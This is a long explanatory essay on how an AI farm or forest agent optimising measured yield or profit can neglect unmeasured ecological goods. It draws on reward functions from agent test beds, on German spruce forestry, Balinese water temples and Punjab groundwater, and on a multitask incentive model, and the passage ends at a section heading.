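# How an AI land-management agent should weigh measured yield against unmeasured ecological goods

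## What a land-management agent decides and what its yield figure leaves out

A land-management agent is software that chooses actions on a farm or in a forest and carries them out through machines or people, with little step-by-step human direction. Owners usually judge it by yield, the amount of saleable product per hectare in a season or cutting cycle, or by the profit from that yield. The same land also filters drinking water, feeds pollinators, holds soil in place and shelters wildlife. An unmeasured ecological good is a benefit of this kind that appears in neither the agent's data nor its objective, which is the quantity its makers or owner have set it to increase. The difficult questions are how the agent should act when increasing yield reduces some of these goods, and who should decide on the trade-off.

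### One season of maize

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's farm-management contests provide a convenient list of a maize grower's decisions. According to UNL-TAPS's *Competitions*, each team in the 2026 maize contest at North Platte receives a "farm" of four plots, about half an acre in all, and makes six decisions: hybrid, plant density, nitrogen, irrigation, crop insurance and grain sales. Other contests in the series add decisions about applying insecticide or fungicide or killing a cover crop. University staff do the field work. There are prizes for the highest profit, the most efficient use of inputs and the highest yield.

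An agent in charge of a whole farm would work through much the same list. In winter it buys seed, and its choice of hybrid determines how long the crop takes to ripen and how well it tolerates drought. In spring it sets the number of seeds per hectare, then decides how much nitrogen to apply and when. USDA NASS's *2021 Agricultural Chemical Use Survey* (2022) found that farmers applied nitrogen to 95% of US maize acres, at an average of 150 pounds per acre (about 168 kg per hectare). The date matters because nitrogen applied weeks before the plants can absorb it may wash out as nitrate or escape as gas. Next the agent decides what to spray. The same survey found that farmers used herbicides on 96% of maize acres, fungicides on 19% and insecticides on 14%, so they spray for weeds almost automatically but use judgement about insects and usually decide not to spray. Through the summer the agent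 irrigates, if the farm has irrigation.

The contest leaves out two other decisions. The agent also decides whether to plough up to the fence or leave a margin of grass and flowers, and whether to lay drains. Drains are buried pipes that let machines onto a wet field earlier and give roots air, but they also carry dissolved nitrate quickly into the nearest ditch. The agent makes these choices once, and their effects last for years.

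The agents that researchers train today make a narrower set of decisions. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a test bed in which language models manage simulated crops. About every ten days, the agent can do nothing, apply a fertiliser or, in most versions, irrigate. In a separate task, it chooses maize or soybean and a planting week once a year for 19 years. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) also gives its agent control of fertiliser and water, over a simulated wheat season of 241 days. Neither study lets the agent decide whether to keep or plough a field margin.

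### The slower decisions in a forest

A forest agent rarely makes decisions and waits decades to see their results. It chooses which species to plant, thins the stand a few times so the remaining trees grow thicker, and decides at what age to fell them.

The best age to fell a stand of trees depends on what the agent maximises. Let $V(t)$ be the timber volume per hectare at age $t$. An agent that maximises wood per year over repeated cycles fells when the average $V(t)/t$ peaks, which happens where $V'(t) = V(t)/t$. If we leave aside replanting costs and the value of the bare land, an owner who counts interest at a rate $r$ fells when the stand's growth rate, $V'(t)/V(t)$, has dropped to $r$. Suppose the average peaks at 80 years. At that age the stand grows by 1/80, or 1.25%, a year, so an owner who could earn 3% elsewhere would have felled it much earlier. Neither rule includes the hollow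 trunks and rotting wood that accumulate mostly in older stands. The consequences of leaving them out can take a whole generation of trees to appear, as they did in Germany's planted spruce forests.

### How a harvest becomes a number

Even yield is first recorded as an estimate. *Yield Monitor Calibration* (Nielsen, 2020) describes the device that most large maize farms rely on. A sensor in the combine harvester's grain elevator produces an electrical signal as grain passes. Software converts the signal into a grain flow rate, combines it with the distance travelled, header width and grain moisture, and logs an estimated yield for that spot every second or two. A combine with a fifteen-foot header, driving at five miles an hour and logging every two seconds, records about 200 estimates per acre.

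Nielsen puts the error of a yield monitor straight off the shelf at up to 100%, and at 7 to 10% late in the harvest if the farmer calibrated it only at the start. According to UNL CropWatch's *Checks and Adjustments to Ensure Quality Yield Data Collection* (2013), a well-calibrated system should come within 1% to 3% of a field's total. But yield also gets an independent check that few other quantities on a farm do, because the buyer weighs the grain and pays by the scale ticket.

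Yield gets attention largely because it is easy to measure and tied to money. The machine that cuts the crop also records the yield, so one more reading costs almost nothing. The figure is available on the day of harvest, the grain has a market price, and the person who pays for the agent owns the grain. By 2023, 68% of large US crop farms used yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps, according to USDA ERS's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Governments also publish yield estimates, while nobody publishes a monthly count of the wild bees on the same acres. In November 2026 the US agriculture department cut its estimate of the national maize yield to 179.6 bushels per acre, or about 11.3 tonnes per hectare, and DTN Progressive Farmer reported it under the headline *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026).

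Farmers care about more than yield. In Informa Markets' *USDA*, a trade-press summary of the department's findings, 55% of farms that adopted yield monitors or maps did so to raise yields, and 40% did so to improve their soils or reduce environmental impacts. However, these tools measure only the grain.

### From yield to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and shifts towards those that score well, the objective takes the form of a reward function: a formula that turns what happened into a score. Gui and colleagues use this one for maize:

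$$\text{profit} = Y - 3.5\,N - 0.05\,W$$

Here $Y$ is the grain harvest and $N$ the nitrogen applied, both in kilograms per hectare, and $W$ is irrigation in millimetres. The formula counts everything in kilograms of grain. At the 2021 average rate, nitrogen would subtract about 590 kg from a harvest of some 11,300 kg. The agent gains by adding another kilogram of nitrogen as long as that kilogram produces more than 3.5 kg of grain. The formula subtracts the same amount for each kilogram of nitrogen, whether it ends up in the plant or in a stream.

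*NDRL* (2025), an irrigation and nitrogen agent for cotton, rewards crop yield and subtracts penalties for stress. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents run four growing compartments for a year, calculates the margin as harvest revenue minus the costs of electricity, heat, carbon dioxide, planting, cleaning and overhead. It counts carbon dioxide as an input with a market price and includes no charge for emissions.

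A reward function can also include more than the market does. Gui and colleagues wrote one for water stewardship, with $y$ as the yield relative to a reference harvest and $h(z)$ as the square of $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise:

$$R = y - 0.10\,\frac{W}{500} - 4\,h(0.80 - y) - 2\,h\!\left(\frac{W}{500} - 1\right)$$

The agent is penalized slightly for all the water it uses, more steeply for water above 500 mm, and again if yield drops below 80% of the reference. At 600 mm the two water penalties are 0.12 and 0.08, which together equal a fifth of a reference harvest. Gui and colleagues also found that a language model learning from yield alone could still improve on the water objective, and on a similar one for nutrients, once the prompt stated them. That result comes from simulation, but it suggests that such an agent's objective depends partly on what someone chooses to write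 in the prompt.

The agent's principal is the person or body whose instructions it is meant to follow, such as the farmer, the landowner or a company that manages the land for them. Season profit is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the principal wants, which might be a farm that still supports the family in thirty years. A side effect is a change that the agent causes but its objective does not mention, such as soil compacted by heavy machines. An externality is economists' term for a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Compacted soil on the farmer's own field is only a side effect, but nitrate in a town's well is also an externality. The town is an affected party, meaning that it bears the agent's effects without being its principal.

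### Five reasons a good goes unmeasured

Goods drop out of the agent's arithmetic for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

No sensor exists for some ecological goods. Ground beetles and ladybirds eat aphids and so prevent outbreaks, but no instrument on a tractor can record an outbreak that didn't happen. Ecologists infer the benefit by caging predators out of sample plots and comparing the damage with that in open plots.

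Some ecological goods go unmeasured because the method is too expensive. To learn which wild bees use a field margin, somebody has to walk it repeatedly in good weather, net the insects and identify many of them under a microscope. A researcher can do this for a few fields, but a farm will not do it for all of its fields every year.

Some effects appear years later. Losing a millimetre of topsoil a year from a slope removes about 13 tonnes of soil per hectare annually, but measured yield may not fall for a long time because extra fertiliser masks the loss.

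Other effects occur off the farm. Nitrate from the farm's drains reaches the town downstream, and the town pays to treat its water. The farm's accounts show an ordinary harvest because they don't include that cost.

People also disagree about what some things are worth, and measuring those things doesn't settle the disagreement. Anyone can count the dead standing trees in a wood, but one forester may see them as lost timber and a possible breeding place for bark beetles, while another sees them as the reason the wood has woodpeckers.

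The reasons overlap, since nitrate moving towards deep groundwater does its harm late and to someone else. The distinction still matters in practice, because cheaper instruments would help with the bees but do little for the town unless someone also changed the objective. In the crop-planning task of Gui and colleagues, the agent's prompt includes current readings of soil emissions of ammonia and of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The agent's objective, however, is to maximise gross revenue, so these emissions count only through their effect on later harvests.

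### Advice, automated machinery and an agent that sets the plan

How much an omission matters depends on how much the software decides. The University of Cambridge, announcing a 2022 paper by Asaf Tzachor and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives examples that fall into three levels. The first is advice, where drones and sensors detect disease or dry soil and the farmer decides what to do. The second is automated machinery, such as a self-driving combine that harvests without an operator after a person has chosen the field and the day. The third is an agent that sets the plan, where algorithms have full authority over tilling, planting, fertilising, monitoring and harvesting.

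Automated steering is already common. USDA ERS found it on 52% of midsize and 70% of large US crop farms in 2023. It takes over the driving but does not change the plan. A planning agent, by contrast, does not need its own robots. In the Nebraska contests, university staff carry out whatever the teams decide, so software could already take a team's place.

When an agent only gives advice, the farmer can check it against knowledge the agent lacks. A farmer advised to fertilise the lower field may know that the neighbour's well is beside it, or that lapwings nest in its wet corner, and ignore the advice without writing down why. Once the agent sets the plan, that knowledge affects the decision only if somebody has put it into the agent's data, objective, limits or instructions.

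### An early warning, and the case for yield

Tzachor and colleagues were early to describe what could happen if developers program an AI system only to deliver the best short-term crop yield. In their scenario, the system overuses fertiliser, lets soil erode, poisons ecosystems with pesticides and pollutes the surrounding waterways with surplus nitrogen. They argue from precedent, since earlier technologies that raised yields also brought new pests, pollution and a loss of biodiversity. They blame a failure to anticipate these effects more than the technologies themselves, and they want applied ecologists involved in the design of AI systems from the start.

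This scenario is based on reasoning, not an experiment, and one part of it needs qualifying. An agent that maximises yield alone has no reason to save fertiliser, but one that uses the profit formula above does, and profit is the default in *AgriManager*. Market prices therefore already limit some of the waste that Tzachor and colleagues feared, but they don't limit harm that costs the farmer nothing, such as the polluted stream.

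The opposing concern is that people need food and farmers need income. Tzachor and colleagues acknowledge the need for food, citing an estimated two billion people without secure access to it, some 690 million of them malnourished, and they expect AI to help. It is less clear how much an extra bushel of Nebraska maize would help these people, since much of the US maize crop becomes animal feed and fuel ethanol.

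Good (2026), in *Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline*, reports a US government forecast that net farm income will fall 11.8% in 2026, to $143.6 billion, which after inflation is still above the average of the previous twenty years. Crop growers look worse off than that total suggests. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the main US farm lobby, estimates in *Persistent Losses Leave Farmers Needing Economic Support* that growers of nine principal crops would lose $31 billion in 2026 without federal aid. A lobby has reason to choose a method that shows large losses, but a grower near break-even still depends on yield. Giving up 5% of the 2026 average yield would mean losing nine bushels per acre. The farmer would bear that whole loss, while much of the benefit, in cleaner water, would go to the town downstream.

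## Three cases in which managing land for one product damaged what was not counted

A grower who gives up yield to protect a stream sees the loss at the next harvest. If the grower doesn't protect the stream, the damage can take decades to appear and may never show up in the harvest. Foresters in the German states, rice planners in Bali and the government of India each ran a long campaign to raise output of one product, and historians and scientists have since studied the effects on what the campaigns did not count. People did the optimising without software, using sample plots, planting orders and price guarantees.

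### Spruce in the German states

In the eighteenth century wood heated houses and fired salt works and smelters, and officials in the German states feared that it would run out. Their treasuries also wanted to know how much money the forests would bring in each year. The historian Henry Lowood (1990), in *The Calculating Forester*, describes how foresters learned to tell them. In one method from the 1760s, assistants walked through a wood side by side, carrying boxes of nails in five colours, one colour for each size of tree, and drove a nail into every trunk. Each man set out with a known number of nails, so the nails left in his box gave the count. Foresters also measured sample trees to find how much wood a "standard tree" of each size contained. With $n_i$ trees in size class $i$, and a volume $v_i$ for the standard tree of that class, the timber in the forest is

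$$V = \sum_i n_i v_i$$

Tables of expected growth then let them project $V$ forward and set a yearly cut that the forest could replace.

This arithmetic works best when the trees are alike. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which made the case famous, the political scientist James C. Scott argues that foresters then made the forest resemble their tables. They cleared mixed woods, removed the undergrowth and planted conifers of a single age in straight rows. Norway spruce was a favourite because it grew fast and sold well. The change lasted. In *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason, 1969), the Munich forester estimated that spruce and pine made up 70% of Germany's main tree species, on cutting cycles of about 80 to 120 years.

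The tables recorded timber and firewood. According to Scott, they left out grazing, acorns for pigs, leaves for bedding, resin, bark, medicinal plants and game. Villagers lost these as soon as the plantations replaced the old woods. The hollow trees also disappeared. Foresters later tried to replace some of what was lost by hanging nest boxes for birds that had lived in the hollows, reintroducing spiders, and raising ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after.

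The loss that made the case famous took about a century to show clearly, according to Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968). Many pure spruce stands grew excellently in the first generation and much worse in the second. Foresters grade a site by the height of its trees at a given age. Plochmann estimated that sites fell one or two grades over two or three generations of spruce, which meant 20 to 30% less wood. He blamed a breakdown in the cycling of nutrients between trees and soil. On Scott's reading, the first generation grew so well because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up.

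That figure of 20 to 30% is widely repeated but rests on thin evidence. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, traces the reports to a 1923 study of second and third crops of spruce in the Saxon state forests, and concludes that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. According to FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, later investigations have not confirmed an extensive problem. The review gives two reasons why the question is hard to settle. Foresters rarely keep records from one cutting cycle to the next, and most existing comparisons began because somebody was already worried, so they over-represent troubled land.

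When researchers did measure successive crops on the same ground in Bavaria, they found that growth had increased. Röhle (1997), in *Änderung von Bonität und Ertragsniveau in südbayerischen Fichtenbeständen*, compared old and new spruce stands on two sites. At Sachsenried, the old stand had held 180 cubic metres of timber per hectare at the age of 33, while the new one held 339 at 29. On the second site, the old stand had held 356 cubic metres at 32, and the new one held 341 at 25. Röhle suspected that changes in climate, carbon dioxide and airborne nitrogen were the cause. The sites were unusually rich, and the nitrogen may have made up for nutrients the soil was losing, so his measurements don't rule out Plochmann's mechanism. But they make a general loss of a quarter of the wood hard to believe.

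Plantations elsewhere help show when the loss is real. In South Australia the second crop of radiata pine grew about 30% less than the first. FAO reports that foresters had burned the debris after felling, which destroyed organic matter, and had then let grass invade. Once they stopped burning, controlled the weeds and planted better stock, the second and third crops outgrew the first. Growth of Chinese fir fell about 10% between the first and second crops and up to a further 40% by the third, on land where people carried off whole trees and nearly all the litter. In Swaziland, Evans measured three successive crops of pine in a large plantation with no thinning or fertiliser and found no decline on 86% of the area. All of these were single-species plantations, so how the soil is treated between crops seems to matter more than the monoculture itself.

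Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, raises a separate objection to Scott, that he treats one kind of forester as if it were the whole profession. By the 1880s, German foresters were warning about disease and poor soil under monocultures. A school of "biological" forestry grew up around that criticism and recommended mixed stands, natural regeneration and methods fitted to each site. Jönsson's main evidence comes from Sweden, where Henrik Hesselman, a government scientist who worked closely with industry, attacked pure conifer stands as bad for the soil and therefore irrational. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, also point out that Germany had no central forest administration except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany, so the picture of a single state imposing a single plan needs qualification.

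Plochmann supports Scott's argument less clearly than Scott implies. In the 1969 interview he recalled that German foresters, wary of a foreign species, had planted Douglas fir in small groups among beech and spruce. The firs outgrew the trees around them and blew down in storms. He had come to favour large, pure stands of Douglas fir, because that is how the tree grows in its native range after fires.

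German foresters began the correction themselves and established mixed stands on some scale in the 1920s and 1930s, but a great deal of spruce remained when a series of droughts began in 2018. Thünen Institute (2023), the federal research body that runs the national forest surveys, reports that 2019 was the first year in which whole stands died over wide areas, and that a record 4.4% of spruces died in 2022. Bark beetles, which breed under the bark of weakened trees, hit the drought-damaged stands hardest. The institute also warned, through the science news service idw, that spruce was dying over large areas below 700 metres. NW-FVA (2022), a regional forest institute, found that the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt had lost more than a third of its spruces since the previous survey.

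The 2022 national inventory put wood growth at 9.4 cubic metres per hectare a year, 16% below the 2012 figure. Thünen Institute (2024) attributes the fall partly to storms, drought and beetles and partly to the loss of fast-growing spruce. The institute's inventory brochure also records that the stock of spruce timber has shrunk and that the forest has turned from a carbon store into a carbon source. In Bavaria, which has fared better, the forest institute LWF reports very high timber stocks despite the damage, with more broadleaved trees and mixed forest than before.

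The recent dieback differs from the decline Plochmann described, and it is more worrying for anyone who relies on yield. That earlier decline would have appeared gradually in the growth figures. But Röhle's spruces were growing faster than ever until at least the early 1990s, so a forester watching only growth would have had little reason to expect the dieback a generation later. Spruce monoculture doesn't explain all of the damage, since a warming climate made the droughts worse and other species suffered too. In 2022 only 13% of Germany's pines were free of visible damage, the lowest share on record.

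### Rice terraces in Bali

Indonesia was importing large amounts of rice in the late 1960s, and its government judged farm policy by how much more rice the country could grow. On Bali that meant more rice per harvest and more harvests per year. Farmers on the island's terraces who shared a canal already belonged to a subak, an irrigation association, and groups of subaks met at water temples to agree on a calendar for planting and the accompanying rites.

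According to Rethink's interview-based account, the calendar spread the demand for water so that there was enough for everyone, and it let farmers control pests by flooding their fields after harvest. Flooding works only if neighbours do it together. When a whole block of terraces is without rice at the same time, the insects and rats have nowhere to go and their numbers collapse. If one farm is still growing rice, the pests move there and come back later.

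In the 1970s officials promoted fast-growing rice varieties, along with fertiliser and pesticide on credit, and pressed farmers to plant as often as they could instead of waiting for the temples. This brought extra harvests at first, but within a few years neighbouring subaks were planting at different times, water ran short in places, and pests moved from field to field because there was always rice growing nearby. By the 1980s, according to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, Balinese rice yields were falling.

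The anthropologist Stephen Lansing suspected that the abandoned calendar was the reason, and told development officials so. They carried on. He and the ecologist James Kremer then built a computer model of two river basins in southern Bali, which they described in *Emergent Properties of Balinese Water Temple Networks* (1993). It works like this:

1. The model contains 172 subaks in their real positions along the rivers. At the start, each receives a random cropping plan, meaning a choice of rice and of planting months.
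2. Month by month, the program uses rainfall to calculate the flow in each stretch of river and subtracts what the subaks upstream take. Rice that gets too little water yields less.
3. Pests multiply wherever rice is growing, spread to nearby fields and die back in fields without a crop. They also reduce the harvest.
4. At the end of the year, each subak compares its harvest with those of its closest neighbours. If one of them did better, the subak copies the most successful neighbour's plan. If none did, it keeps its own.
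5. The next year begins with the new set of plans.

The subaks in the model come to coordinate their planting, although none of them aims to or knows the basin's total harvest. When two neighbours happen to share a calendar, they also share their fallow months, so they lose less rice to pests. Other subaks copy them because their harvests are larger, and the block with a common calendar grows. More of its members then want water in the same weeks, until the shortage reduces their harvests more than pests would and a subak at the edge does better with a different calendar. The blocks settle at a size where losses from pests and from water shortage roughly balance.

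After about ten simulated years, the pattern of calendars looked much like the real groupings of subaks under their temples, and average harvests had risen. Lansing and Kremer had also tested fixed arrangements, from a single calendar for everyone to complete independence, and coordination at the scale of the temples gave the best harvests. The US National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, a summary of research it funded, reports that in runs with historical rainfall the temple system was far more effective than the government's policy.

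A farmer at the top of a canal gets water first whatever happens, so why would that farmer join in? Lansing and the economist John Miller (2005), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback*, modeled the problem with two farms and two possible planting dates. A perfect harvest is worth 1. If both farms plant on the same date, the downstream farm runs short of water and loses $\delta$. If they plant on different dates, pests move between them and each farm loses $\rho$.

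| | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date | $1$ | $1-\delta$ | $2-\delta$ |
| Different dates | $1-\rho$ | $1-\rho$ | $2-2\rho$ |

The upstream farmer always prefers that both plant on the same date. The downstream farmer agrees only if $\rho > \delta$, meaning that pests would destroy more of the crop than a water shortage would. Their combined harvest is larger on a shared date whenever $2\rho > \delta$. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.3. The total is then 1.7 on a shared date and 1.6 on different dates, but the downstream farmer still prefers different dates. The upstream farmer can change that by letting some extra water through, which is worth doing to avoid the pest damage.

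Critics have raised both technical and historical objections to this work. Marco Janssen (2007), in *Coordination in Irrigation Systems*, reran the original model and found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to how pests behave and how farmers decide. Stefan Helmreich (1999), in *Digitizing 'Development'*, argued that the simulation leaves out politics and the colonial past, and Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin has argued that Balinese kings had a much larger part in irrigation than Lansing allows. A model in which copying produces temple-like groups shows that the real groups could have arisen that way, but not that they did. That is enough for land management, because the argument against continuous planting depends on how pests and water behave, not on who invented the calendar.

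Farmers corrected the policy themselves by returning to the temple schedules during the 1980s, and officials eventually acknowledged how much harm the change had done. The return came roughly ten to fifteen years after the first planting orders, whereas the correction for spruce took a century or more. The farmers who were losing rice could change the planting date themselves, and they saw new results every few months.

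Lansing and Kremer judged the temples by rice yield. The government's plan failed by its own measure because it maximised the number of plantings on each field and ignored how each field affects its neighbours. Rice yield did not reflect other damage. Marion and colleagues (2005), in *Coral skeletal δ15N reveals isotopic traces of an agricultural revolution*, found a chemical signal of fertiliser nitrogen in corals off Bali, dating from the years when fertiliser use spread. Harm to a reef does not reduce a farmer's rice harvest, and the return of the temple calendar did not by itself reduce fertiliser use.

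### Wheat and rice in Punjab

In 1966, after a severe drought, India imported about ten million tonnes of grain, most of it American wheat. As the government worked its way out of that dependence, it measured progress in tonnes harvested per hectare and tonnes delivered to the public grain stores. Punjab, a small and mostly flat state in the north-west, became the centre of the effort.

Farmers in Punjab took up short-stemmed wheat varieties that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, and grew them with fertiliser and irrigation. The state bought their wheat, and later their rice, at guaranteed prices. Rice had been a minor crop, grown on some 230,000 hectares in 1960–61. It now covers more than three million hectares each summer, and wheat follows on much of the same land in winter.

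This worked extremely well as a way of growing food. Punjab's wheat yield rose from about 1.2 tonnes per hectare in 1960–61 to around five in good recent years, and its yield of milled rice rose from about one tonne to more than four. India's total wheat harvest grew from roughly 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Higher yields may also have kept some land elsewhere from being ploughed. Given conditions in India in 1966, it would have been unreasonable to tell Punjab's farmers to hold back.

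The uncounted loss was groundwater. Rice stands in flooded fields, and farmers planted the early crop in the hot, dry weeks before the monsoon, so they pumped groundwater. The soil scientist G. S. Hira reported that the water table was deeper than about ten metres under only 3% of central Punjab in 1973, but under 90% by 2004. In *Satellite-based estimates of groundwater depletion in India* (2009), Matthew Rodell, Isabella Velicogna and James Famiglietti used a pair of satellites that detect changes in the mass of water below them. They estimated that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan together lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008, and that the average water table fell by about a third of a metre a year.

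More recent figures are little better. India's Central Ground Water Board estimated in 2023 that Punjab pumped 27.8 cubic kilometres of groundwater a year, 164% of the 17.0 that could be withdrawn sustainably. In its 2024 assessment, the board put the figure at 157% and classed 115 of the state's 153 administrative blocks as over-exploited.

Yields kept rising through most of this period, because a crop grows equally well on water from ten metres down and from forty. The falling water table instead raises the cost of pumping. The energy needed to lift water is proportional to its depth, so pumping the same volume from three times as deep takes about three times the electricity. But Punjab has supplied farm pumps with free power for most of the time since 1997, so for most of that time farmers have not paid for the extra electricity. They still have to pay for deeper wells and stronger pumps,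 which farmers with little land find hardest to afford. The profit formula that Gui and colleagues give their simulated maize agent also leaves out the depth of the water, because it uses a fixed cost for each millimetre of irrigation.

The main attempt to correct this was a 2009 Punjab law that forbids farmers to transplant rice before a set date in June, so that more of the crop's water comes from the monsoon and less evaporates in the worst of the heat. Later planting delays the harvest and leaves farmers little time to clear the rice straw before they sow wheat, so many burn it. *Tradeoffs between groundwater conservation and air pollution from agricultural fires in northwest India* (Balwinder-Singh et al., 2019) found that the delay concentrated the burning into fewer days, raised peak fire intensity by 39%, and pushed the fires into November, when still air traps the smoke over Delhi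 and the surrounding plain. The law protected groundwater but damaged another unmeasured good, air quality, for people outside Punjab.

### Which losses return to the yield record

Sorting the damage by loss, rather than by country, brings out the difference that matters most for an agent judged by yield.

| Loss | When it appeared | Did it reduce the measured yield? |
|---|---|---|
| Pest control and water sharing in Bali | Within a few years | Yes, for the same farmers |
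| Soil organic matter under South Australian pine | In the second crop | Yes, by about 30% until foresters changed their methods |
| Soil fertility under German spruce | After about a century | On some sites; how many is disputed |
| The forest's resistance to drought in Germany | From 2018 | Yes, suddenly and after decades of good growth |
| Groundwater in Punjab | Over several decades | Hardly at all so far; it raises the cost of pumping |
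| Villagers' grazing and hollow trees in Germany | As plantations replaced the old woods | No |
| Clean water over Bali's reefs | As fertiliser use spread | No |
| Clean air in Delhi in November | After the 2009 planting rule | No |

An agent that optimizes only for yield can in principle learn from the losses in the upper rows, if it looks at a large enough area for long enough. In Bali, software running a single field would have treated the pests as random, like hail, but with data from the whole valley it could have found that they depended on when the neighbours planted.

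Forests are harder, partly because each cutting cycle gives one result per century and partly because of interest. Suppose a forest agent knows for certain that its methods will cut the next harvest by 25%, and that this harvest is a hundred years away. At an interest rate of 3%, a loss that far off counts for

$$\frac{0.25}{1.03^{100}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3% of a harvest today. An agent with perfect foresight would accept the damage in exchange for a gain of 2% now. Its arithmetic would be correct, and the soil would still be poorer.

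Foresight does not help with the last three rows, because rice yields do not depend on the reef and Punjab's wheat yields do not depend on Delhi's air. However long an agent recorded yields, the records would give it no reason to change its management. These goods therefore need other protection, such as a price, a limit, an instruction or a person with the power to object.

Even when poor yields lead people to correct their management, they restore only what production needs. South Australian foresters learned to conserve organic matter because pine needs it. Hesselman, the Swedish critic of monocultures, regretted that the heather moors were disappearing and asked for part of them to become a national park. He also welcomed planting timber on the rest, and thought that the more was planted, the better it would be for the country's economy.

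### How far this history applies to software

We can't infer from three cases of damage how often such damage occurs. Scott and Lansing wrote about their cases because they were striking, just as foresters compared successive crops mainly where they already feared a decline. The Swedish and German critics of monoculture, and the Swazi pines whose third crop grew as well as the second, are reminders that managing land for one product sometimes doesn't do the damage we would expect from theory.

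In all three cases, somebody had attached a reward to the measured figure, so measurement alone did not cause the harm. German treasuries wanted revenue, Indonesian officials tied credit to a package of seed and chemicals, and Punjab's farmers responded sensibly to guaranteed prices and free electricity. Economists have a theory of why rewarding one task draws effort away from others. An AI agent given the prices Punjab's farmers faced would probably have planted the same rice, and a farmer who asked it to save water would have been asking it to lose money. Charging for electricity would have done more for the aquifer than using a better-designed agent.

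The histories do show that careful, well-informed people can raise a measured product for decades while something it depends on gets worse, and that the measurements can look excellent until shortly before the failure. Software with the same objective and data would have had no better warning. It could have some advantages over an eighteenth-century forester, since it can simulate a century of growth in minutes, and in Bali a simulation helped make the case for the temples. But German forestry also had dissenters who walked in the woods and disliked what they saw, and Balinese farmers could return to their old calendar because no software controlled their planting. A company that runs one agent on every farm in a valley would be in much the same position as the Indonesian planners. If the agent recommended the same planting week to every farm, they would all need the river at once.

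## Why raising a measured quantity can drain an unmeasured one

In Punjab the government paid for grain and charged farmers little for the water they pumped, so farmers put their effort into grain. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave a general account of this problem for employment contracts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where they asked how an employer should pay someone who has two tasks when the employer can measure only one. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers by test results. Critics argued that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, so a plain salary would be better.

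### Two tasks and one bonus

Suppose a hired farm manager must bring in a harvest and look after the soil, putting effort $e_1$ into the harvest and $e_2$ into the soil. The employer sees only the harvest $x$, which depends on $e_1$ and on luck, and pays a wage of $\alpha x + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is a bonus per tonne and $\beta$ is a fixed salary. The manager's burden of working, $c$, depends on the total effort $e_1 + e_2$. The argument relies on this assumption, which means that each hour spent on the harvest makes another hour on the soil harder to spare.

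Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it. A manager on a fixed salary will then split the day as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the harvest, only time spent on the harvest raises the manager's pay, so the manager neglects the soil entirely. If a farm with neglected soil is worth nothing, the best bonus is zero, even when the harvest is measured perfectly.

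If the tasks compete less completely, some bonus is usually worth paying. For a manager who is indifferent to risk, the best one is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the harvest and on the soil, respectively. The term $c_{12}$ measures how much harder extra harvest work makes the next hour on the soil, and $c_{22}$ measures how much harder extra soil work makes it. Suppose $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1. If the tasks don't compete, the ratio $c_{12}/c_{22}$ is 0 and the manager should get the full value of the extra harvest as a bonus. At a ratio of 0.8, the best bonus drops to 0.2. The ratio is negative when one task makes the other easier, as when a manager who walks the rows to check the crop also notices where soil is washing away. At −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, more than the harvest alone would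 justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that strong rewards for output suit workers who own the asset better than employees, because owners already lose money when it deteriorates. Ownership therefore gives a farmer a reason to protect their own soil, but not the town's drinking water. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting the activities that compete with the unmeasured task, or giving the two tasks to different people. On a farm, software could run the cropped fields while an ecologist looked after the margins, as long as the software couldn't move the boundary between them.

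Unlike the manager, software has no amount of work that it will do willingly and divide as the owner asks. An agent trained only on profit resembles a manager paid entirely by bonus. It also has to divide limited resources, and on a farm the most obvious one is land.

### Ten units of land

Suppose a farm has 10 units of land. Each unit produces one unit of yield, $y$, if the agent plants crops on it, or one unit of habitat, $h$, if the agent leaves it alone, so $y + h = 10$. The farm's true value to its owner is $\ln y + \ln h$, so each additional unit of either good is worth less than the one before. The agent's objective includes only $y$.

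| Yield $y$ | Habitat $h$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Going from 3 to 4 units of crop gains 0.29 in value from the yield and loses 0.15 from the habitat, which is a good trade. Going from 8 to 9 gains only 0.12 and loses 0.69. The agent's score rises by one unit in both cases.

A good pilot season therefore proves little about later ones. A pilot that took this farm from 3 cropped units to 5 would raise yield by two-thirds and make the owner better off, and a perfect habitat survey would confirm the gain. But an agent with the same objective would continue past 5, and by 7 the whole gain would be gone. A farm that already crops six of its ten units would lose value from the agent's first step, so a successful trial on a lightly farmed holding is poor evidence that the agent would benefit an intensively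 farmed one.

The turning point also depends on how much the owner cares about each good. If yield counted three times as much as habitat, value would peak at 7.5 instead of 5. But an agent that maximises yield alone would go past that point too.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

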